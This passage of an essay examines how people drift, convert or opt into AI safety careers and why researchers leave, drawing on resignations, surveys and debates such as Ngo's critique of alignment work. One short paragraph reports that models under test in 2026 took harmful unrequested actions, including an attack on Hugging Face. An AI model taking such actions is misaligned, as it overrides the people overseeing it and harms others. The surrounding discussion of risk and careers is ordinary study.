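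It is less certain that her values changed. She says effective altruism gave her permission to stop resisting an urge to save the world, which suggests she already had the urge. If so, she drifted into a community but didn't drift in Ullmann-Margalit's full sense. Before publishing her doubts, she asked her friends whether they would still want her around if she decided that AI safety wasn't important. They said they would, at least as long as she didn't start working against it. Disagreeing was less risky than she had feared, but she had been avoiding that risk for years.

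Irpan's case shows that someone can enter AI safety work while keeping some distance from its community. He supported effective altruism from about 2015 to 2018 without considering himself part of it, and later felt little attachment or hostility toward it. He thinks the AI safety community is worth some involvement, but not deep involvement. He insists that people should judge the research separately from the community where much of the early writing about it began.

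That may be easier for someone who already works at a large AI company. In the interviews with experienced professionals, five people on the hiring side described questions about applicants' values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events applicants had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. Three organizations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the community. An applicant who notices this has a reason to attend the events even if she doesn't like them.

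Such an applicant joins for reasons she already has, and at first her core doesn't change. But after a year of evenings with safety researchers, she may come to share their outlook without intending to, in which case she has drifted. Or she may learn to talk as if she shared it, as the data scientist did during her course, and then neither her employer nor her new friends will know what she thinks.

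Most of the eleven researchers belonged to one of these communities, but they were interviewed when few other people had heard of AI safety, so their membership is weak evidence that people usually join first and take a job later. Several of the professionals in the later interviews found the field through public discussion of AI and had to learn the community's customs. Drifting is the best guess for how people who joined as students came in. For someone who joins at 45 to improve her chances of getting a job, joining is at first an ordinary decision.

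### The accounts side by side

The table gives the best reading of each account. "Unclear" means the person doesn't describe the alternatives or the effect on their values well enough to tell.

| Account | Belief | Job | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longtime effective altruist**, 2011–2017 | Ordinary revision after long resistance, with a convert's sudden click | Kept her existing work | Already a member of effective altruism |
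| **Data scientist in Finland**, 2018–2022 | No settled view | Kept her existing work | Closest to drifting |
| **Former cybersecurity worker**, 2015–2023 | Unclear; in place by 2015 | Ordinary or opting; felt unable to turn back only later | Unclear; around it for all of adult life |
| **Bengio**, 2019–2023 | Closest to converting, but gradual and largely for reasons | Unclear; redirected his research | Unclear |
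| **Irpan**, 2024 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Kept at a distance |
| **Philosopher who joined Anthropic**, 2025 | Already in place | Closest to opting | Unclear; already worked among people with similar concerns |

Only the last two moved after the field had become well known. The first three moved when people who worried about AI had few colleagues, few jobs to apply for and much weaker models to cite as evidence. The longtime effective altruist could hardly have treated a job in AI policy as an ordinary option in 2011, because almost none existed. An engineer today can read about the dangers in a newspaper and apply to a dozen employers, so ordinary decisions have probably become more common.

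All six also chose to write about themselves, and Irpan published his essay partly because he already had a blog. People are more likely to write a long essay about a change that troubled them, so these accounts make converting and opting look more common than they are.

### People who considered the work and declined

The largest gap in the evidence is about people who considered AI safety work and did something else. This gap matters particularly for studying opting, because an engineer who weighs a new life against her present one and says no has opted just as much as one who says yes, but surveys of people in the field won't include her.

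Leaving such people out also makes entrants look more like converts than the whole group of people who consider the work. Suppose 200 engineers seriously consider moving into AI safety. Half feel they have no alternative, and the other half see a real choice.

| | Feel they have no alternative | See a real choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enter the field** | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| **Don't enter** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
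| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Everyone in the first column enters except ten who can't find a job. Most of those who see a real choice decide not to enter. An interviewer who talked only to the 120 entrants would find that 75% had felt they had no alternative, although only half of the people who considered the work felt this way. The numbers are invented, but the bias will appear whenever people who see a real choice are less likely to enter.

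A few sources include people who stayed out of AI safety. According to *Analysis of AI Safety Surveys for Field-Building Insights*, the psychologist Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers about AI safety, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Some of the researchers said the problem was important and that they would work on it, while others felt unqualified or wanted to see more published research first. Most of the researchers couldn't have decided against the field, because they had never heard of it, and feeling unqualified is different from preferring another life. The share who have heard of it is surely much higher now, since the interviews took place before AI safety became widely known.

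Organizations could learn more from the applicants they turn away. In 2026, *Do AI Safety Talent Programmes Work?* examined 17 training programs and fellowships and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their results. The audit proposes comparing applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. Since the two groups would be very similar, a difference in how many were working on AI safety eighteen months later would probably be due to the program. Most programs are too small to do this alone, but they could combine their data.

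Such a study would show whether a fellowship brings people into the field who would otherwise have stayed out. It would show less about how they decided, because everyone who applies has already shown an interest. To find the people who declined, researchers would have to start earlier, for example by asking everyone who signs up for an introductory course the same questions, whether or not they went on.

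Some people probably never get that far. The longtime effective altruist stayed away for six years partly because the people who worried about AI seemed unlike her, and she took the problem seriously only after someone more familiar did. Others who first reacted the same way may never have met such a friend. Nobody has asked them whether they had good reasons to do something else or just disliked the people.

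## How people leave AI safety work, or change while staying in it

Suppose that five years after signing the contract, Nadia no longer works at the nonprofit. She may have moved to another safety organization, changing only her employer. She may have gone back to banking because she was tired or couldn't find another contract, while still expecting AI to cause serious harm. Or she may have stopped believing in the danger. A former colleague who says that Nadia "got out of AI safety" could mean any of these.

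A person can leave an employer, leave the field, or stop believing in the danger, and each change can happen without the others. An engineer who moves from a company's safety team to its product team leaves the field but keeps her employer. A researcher who has stopped believing in the danger may stay because he likes the work, or because of side bets such as his friendships and reputation. Leaving an employer is usually an ordinary decision, since most people keep their values when they move. Leaving the field is more likely to be a big decision, particularly for someone who has organized her life around it. Giving up a belief, like acquiring one, isn't a decision.

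### Role exit

The sociologist Helen Rose Ebaugh, a former nun, studied how people leave roles that matter to them in "Becoming an Ex" (1988). She drew on interviews with 185 people who had given up or lost such a role, including former nuns, doctors, police officers, convicts and alcoholics, as well as divorced people and mothers without custody of their children. Ebaugh described four stages. People first begin to doubt the role, often because of burnout, a disappointment or a change in the organization. They then look for alternatives and compare them with staying. At a turning point they make up their minds, and usually tell others. Finally they learn to live as an "ex", and deal with what other people expect of a former nun or doctor and with whatever is left of the role in themselves.

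Leaving in these stages resembles opting more than the other two modes. People in the second stage believe they have a real choice, and by the turning point they usually know that it matters. In the last stage, the old role is much like the rejected option that Ullmann-Margalit describes as a shadow presence. But the first stage can look more like drifting, because small doubts may build up for years before the person thinks of leaving. Many of these exits are reversible, as when a doctor returns to medicine, so some were probably ordinary decisions.

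Ebaugh interviewed people after they had left, so McKinnon's objection to conversion stories applies to their accounts too. Her sample also can't show how many people have the same doubts and stay.

### Who left what

The table covers seven people who explained their departures in public, or whose reasons journalists reported.

| Who, and when | What they left | The field | Belief in the danger |
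|---|---|---|---|
| **Steven Adler**, 2024 | OpenAI | Unclear | Kept |
| **A policy researcher**, 2024 | OpenAI | Meant to stay | Kept |
| **Geoffrey Irving**, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Stayed | Kept |
| **Mrinank Sharma**, 2026 | Anthropic | Apparently left | Kept, among other worries |
| **Richard Möhn**, 2020 | Independent research | Left, then partly returned | Kept |
| **Jacob Coxon**, 2026 | Anthropic | Did not work in it | Kept |
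| **Adrià Garriga-Alonso**, 2025 | A safety research job | Unclear | Largely lost |

Adler had spent four years at OpenAI, where he led safety research. In *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2025) quotes him calling the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He also wrote that when he thought about where to raise a family, or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would last that long. His expectations about AI affected how he thought about his own future, so he may well have gone through a big change. If so, it probably happened before he resigned, and he didn't mention what else he had considered doing.

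The policy researcher left at about the same time, after almost three and a half years. A senior colleague had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team they worked with, and the researcher no longer saw a place there for their kind of work. They thought they could pursue the same mission better outside the company, and planned to rest, read and talk to many people before choosing another job. This was an ordinary decision, because the goal stayed the same and only the best way to pursue it had changed. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling very advanced AI, also resigned in 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He later led a team at Anthropic doing similar research.

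Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* describes an amicable departure. Irving had been research director and then chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He called it his favorite job to date, but was moving back to California for family reasons. He would start a nonprofit there for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. A count of departures from the institute would include him, although he was about to create more jobs in the field.

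Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, seems to have gone much further. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, he resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter. He was worried about several connected crises, including AI, and had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry and become "invisible". If he thought he could have stayed, and expected the new life to change him for good, he was opting. But his complaint about pressure suggests that he was protecting values he already had, in which case his life may have changed more than he did.

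Möhn's account, *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), has the most practical detail. It describes his four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano, a leading figure in the field, funded him for nine months, but two grantmaking funds then turned him down. He needed about $5,000 a month, lived in southern Japan and, for family reasons, didn't want to move. He also thought he had been wrong to try to produce results and get hired before he had learned enough machine learning.

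Lack of money was only part of why Möhn left. He saw that he could work part time, fill the gaps in his knowledge and try again, but he didn't want to. He had spent four years doing what he thought he should do, and now wanted to do something fun, which for him meant developing software. He later told a reader that he would probably have continued with more funding, especially if he'd had someone to work with. This was an ordinary decision, because he had an alternative and judged it by tastes he had long had. He still thought others should stay, as the second half of his title says. Within a year he was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp, a program for newcomers. The profile beside the LessWrong copy of *I'm leaving AI alignment* mentions projects that he and his colleagues sponsor through an organization called Ashgro, so he seems to have come back in a supporting role.

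### Resigning from other work, and losing a job

Coxon is harder to classify because the work he left wasn't AI safety work. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to ask themselves whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway.

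He therefore left an employer because he believed in the danger, but he didn't leave the field. If he goes on to campaign for safer development, resigning may have been his way into that work. His appeal to others suggests he thought people in his position had a choice, so he probably wasn't converting. Whether he was opting depends on how much he expected to change, which he didn't say in the passages Nolan quotes.

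Two of Coxon's colleagues agreed with much of what he said and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior employees at AI companies were the most worried. So whether someone resigns or stays is not a reliable sign of how dangerous they think AI is. Hubinger and Coxon could agree on the risk but disagree about whether a person does more good inside the company.

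In October 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, an accusation they dispute. The company made the decision, so their departure wasn't a case of opting, converting or drifting. It doesn't fit Ebaugh's stages either, since people can lose a job without ever having doubted it.

### Ceasing to believe in the danger

Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at two safety research organizations, quit his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He had come to think that existing methods would be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* gives his reasons.

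The first part concerns values. In the 2010s, many researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, as game-playing programs did, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people care about. Today's models instead first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks they come to understand human values "fairly innately" as a result.

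Second, Garriga-Alonso thinks researchers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will gain a decisive enough advantage to take control. Models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly from one to the next. People used to fear that the first very powerful system might take control, so researchers would have to get alignment right on the first try.

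How reassuring this is depends on the chance that a failure can't be put right. Suppose there are ten serious failures. If each has a 1% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is comes to:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

If the chance each time is 10%, the total is about 65%. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing took harmful actions nobody had asked for, including an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Both companies took steps to pause training and investigate, which supports Garriga-Alonso's view so far. But the replies to him concern later models. Leike agrees that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models, but says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, where Garriga-Alonso once worked, expects many methods to break down once models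 are superhuman. They disagree mainly about whether experience with today's models will carry over to systems that people can no longer check.

This looks like an ordinary change of belief followed by an ordinary decision about a job, rather than a counter-conversion. Garriga-Alonso gave specific reasons, and evidence about stronger models could prove him wrong. He also seems to have judged the work by the same standard as before, which was whether it was needed to keep AI under control. He changed his estimate of how much it was needed.

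Someone who comes to think AI is much less dangerous may still have good reason to keep working on its safety. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Using the midpoints, his odds fell from about 0.82 to 0.07, the same change he would make after seeing evidence twelve times as likely if the danger was small as if it was large. But Transformer gives even a 5% chance of extinction as its reason for calling AI possibly the biggest threat humanity faces.

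### Changing without leaving

Nadia could also stay at the nonprofit for ten years and become a different person there. In 2026, a resident on a program at Constellation, a workplace in the San Francisco Bay Area where people from many safety organizations have desks, described this kind of change while going through it. People there can easily work, live, eat and spend weekends with others in the field. After most of a summer, the resident had noticed changes in whom they talked to, what they talked about and which career choices seemed reasonable, and suspected there were other changes they hadn't noticed. A colleague was bothered to find that he had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of people around him, and that someone else could tell whom he was copying.

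The resident was mostly glad of the changes. People who care about the same thing make unusual work less lonely, and much of what they learn from each other may be true. But a person's sense of what is normal shifts with that of the people around them. A student's parents might think it reckless for her to leave university to run a safety group, while people at Constellation might think it sensible. After a year there, she may have forgotten that she once agreed with her parents.

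Drifting usually starts this way, but the resident wasn't quite drifting, because they could see that they were changing. Someone who notices the change can choose to carry on, move in with people who do other work, or go home for a while, though they make that choice with values that have already shifted.

Friends who knew someone before they joined AI safety can help them notice how they have changed. The resident planned to interview people in AI safety about their relationships and, where possible, to interview their families, friends and former colleagues too, in order to separate questions that people often confuse. A mother may think that AI is dangerous and still think her son was foolish to drop out of university, or respect his decision and distrust the organization he joined. Relatives can be wrong, and may notice the changes they dislike more than the ones they welcome. But if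 Nadia's sister tells her that Nadia used to ask about other people's work and no longer does, Nadia has learned something she couldn't easily have found out at the office.

Irving noticed a narrower change only after he had left DeepMind. When he moved to the government, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside, because the work he cared about seemed to belong in AI companies. Two years later he called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". Some research does need a company's models and computers, and people who work there easily come to see that research as what matters. Irving thinks groupthink is part of the reason. His judgment had shifted without his noticing, but this wasn't drifting in the full sense because his values hadn't changed.

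### Thinking about leaving

Immersion can also wear people out. One participant in the same residency arrived fairly sure of making a major life change to work in AI safety, but quickly burned out and turned back toward a more conventional path. The participant cited a survey in which 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, to show that such cases weren't limited to one program.

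The resident took the figure from a post about mental health in AI safety by another writer, who had taken it from Luisa Rodriguez's June 2026 interview with Spencer Greenberg on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Greenberg's team had run the survey, which had about 80 respondents. According to a summary of the episode, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% reported burnout and 56% guilt. Just over half said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately.

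The invitation almost certainly came from Clearer Thinking, the organization Greenberg founded. It asked for people who worked, or used to work, on any of a wide range of problems, including AI, climate change, animal welfare and global health. It said the survey was about psychological challenges, so people who had them were probably more likely to take part. The 45% represents about 36 people, an unknown number of whom worked on AI, so it isn't an estimate of how many people in AI safety want to leave. People who think about leaving also may not leave.

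It is also unclear whether these people want to leave because of AI. One reader compared the results with surveys of early-career academics, including one in which 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions and samples differ too much for an exact comparison. But both groups include many people with short contracts, long hours and uncertain prospects, and leaving for those reasons is an ordinary decision about working conditions.

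Greenberg offers another explanation in which people's values don't change. He thinks people value several things for their own sake, and burn out when they put a single moral goal above all of them. On that view, a researcher who leaves to see more of her children may be returning to something she valued all along. If so, her years of neglecting it need more explanation than her leaving does.

### Whether alignment researchers drifted into building more powerful AI

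People can also keep the same job title while their work changes. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that this happened to much of alignment research. He says researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI models can do), but many ended up helping to build the products that sped up the race. He calls the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

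His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Researchers worried about safety developed it for language models, partly as a first step toward supervising systems more capable than people. The method also made the models far more useful. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that wasn't, though the smaller model may have learned to suit those particular raters. Some of the same researchers worked on a model that could look things up online, expecting this to make it more honest. OpenAI then used much of that project's code, and ideas from the feedback work, in ChatGPT. Ngo tells similar stories about DeepMind, where Irving helped to start the work on large language models, and about Anthropic, whose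 first paper presented building a general assistant as a way to study alignment.

Researchers also argued that speeding up now would prevent a more dangerous jump later. If companies hold back while chips keep improving, someone may eventually use all that computing power at once. Ngo objects that people could defend speeding up almost anything by assuming that something else would still limit progress. He complains that the effects were so hard to trace that people could find a good reason for whatever they already wanted to do, and that their colleagues were too afraid of powerful people to say so. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

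The best reply comes from Marks, in a comment on *What just happened?*. He accepts that he is following much the same policy as the researchers Ngo criticizes, and that he should change it if it made things worse. He also agrees the argument about a later jump looks weak in hindsight. But he thinks alignment research was bound to make AI more valuable commercially, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment problems. Ngo would therefore have to count the benefits of the research as well as show that it sped up AI. Marks thinks there are several benefits, including that today's models mostly don't cause havoc and that they write out much of their reasoning in language people can monitor. He also defends starting with a simple method, since researchers can't tell whether a complicated one adds anything until they understand the simple one.

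Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that much of what went well was luck. This is a fair warning, but it also means that nobody, including Ngo, can show that the harms were larger than the benefits. That leaves his charge about motives, which he bases on the poor quality of the arguments and on his own experience.

Some of the leaders probably understood what they were doing too well to count as drifting. Ngo quotes Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, telling a journalist in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Ngo says Christiano opposed this push for larger models inside OpenAI and Irving supported it. People who argue over a plan aren't drifting, even if the plan is bad. Ngo moved slightly toward this view when a commenter showed him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one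 of the founders of the field, had praised a paper on the feedback method. Another commenter explained that Yudkowsky had mainly liked the paper's measurement of where the method stopped working. Ngo still thought the work might have been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

Drifting better describes some of the people who followed. The feedback work began with simple behaviors in toy environments and moved on to language models, then to models that follow instructions. Someone who joined in 2021 to make models more honest may have seen only an interesting research job, and found two years later that she had helped launch one of the fastest-growing products in history. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher in Prague, suggests that people rarely decide to do harm for money. He thinks their beliefs move until the rewarding choice seems harmless or even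 helpful, and that intelligent people just find cleverer justifications. People who avoid looking at where they are going are drifting in the self-deceiving way that Ullmann-Margalit described.

It looks like a considered strategy among several leaders and drift among some of those who joined them. The number of each is unknown. Ngo's memories are useful but need some caution. He found that he had once voted down a post on the community's attitude to AI companies, and thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He is now horrified by how sycophantic he was. The vote is a record from the time, but his change of outlook may have affected his memory of the fear, as can happen with converts.

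### What departures can show

There seem to be no figures for how many people leave AI safety work each year, or how many of them publicly explain why. The best retention figure is the 80% for MATS. That leaves about 90 alumni from this one program who work on something else, and most of them presumably left without an open letter. Many of the 80% may also have moved around within the field. Of 18 fellows whom MATS tracked for five months after an extension of the program, six were doing independent research, four were doctoral students, three worked at established organizations and three were unemployed. A person can count as retained while moving from one short grant to the next, as Möhn could have during his funded months.

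There is even less evidence about companies. Nolan reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. This is one former employee's estimate for one company in a turbulent period, and it includes people like Leike who continued safety work elsewhere.

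People who leave in protest have a reason to say so publicly, while people who leave because of a baby or a better salary usually don't. Suppose 100 people leave in a year, five of them in protest. If four of those five publish their reasons and only two of the other 95 do, two thirds of the public accounts will be protests. Journalists can make protest seem even more common by grouping different cases together. Tech Brew described a pattern of people responsible for AI safety leaving over ethical concerns, but of the first four people it covered, only Sharma was a safety researcher. The others were a researcher who had left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT and two founders of xAI who had posted friendly farewells.

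Even a critic may leave for an undramatic reason. Ngo asked readers not to give him much credit for leaving OpenAI. He said he left mainly because the company had dissolved a colleague's team, and that he could have stayed with less freedom in his research. Someone who knew only his later criticism might assume he had resigned in protest.

Public resignations are much more useful as testimony about particular employers than as evidence of how dangerous AI is, because the people who left and the people who stayed often agree about the danger. Adler, Leike and Coxon had seen how their companies worked, and outsiders can compare their descriptions with those of people who stayed. Coxon's claims are more credible because Hubinger and Marks confirmed some of them while still employed at Anthropic.

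They also leave out everyone who never took such a job. Kulveit points out that Kokotajlo became well known for leaving OpenAI on principle, while someone with even better foresight who had refused to join would have gone unnoticed.
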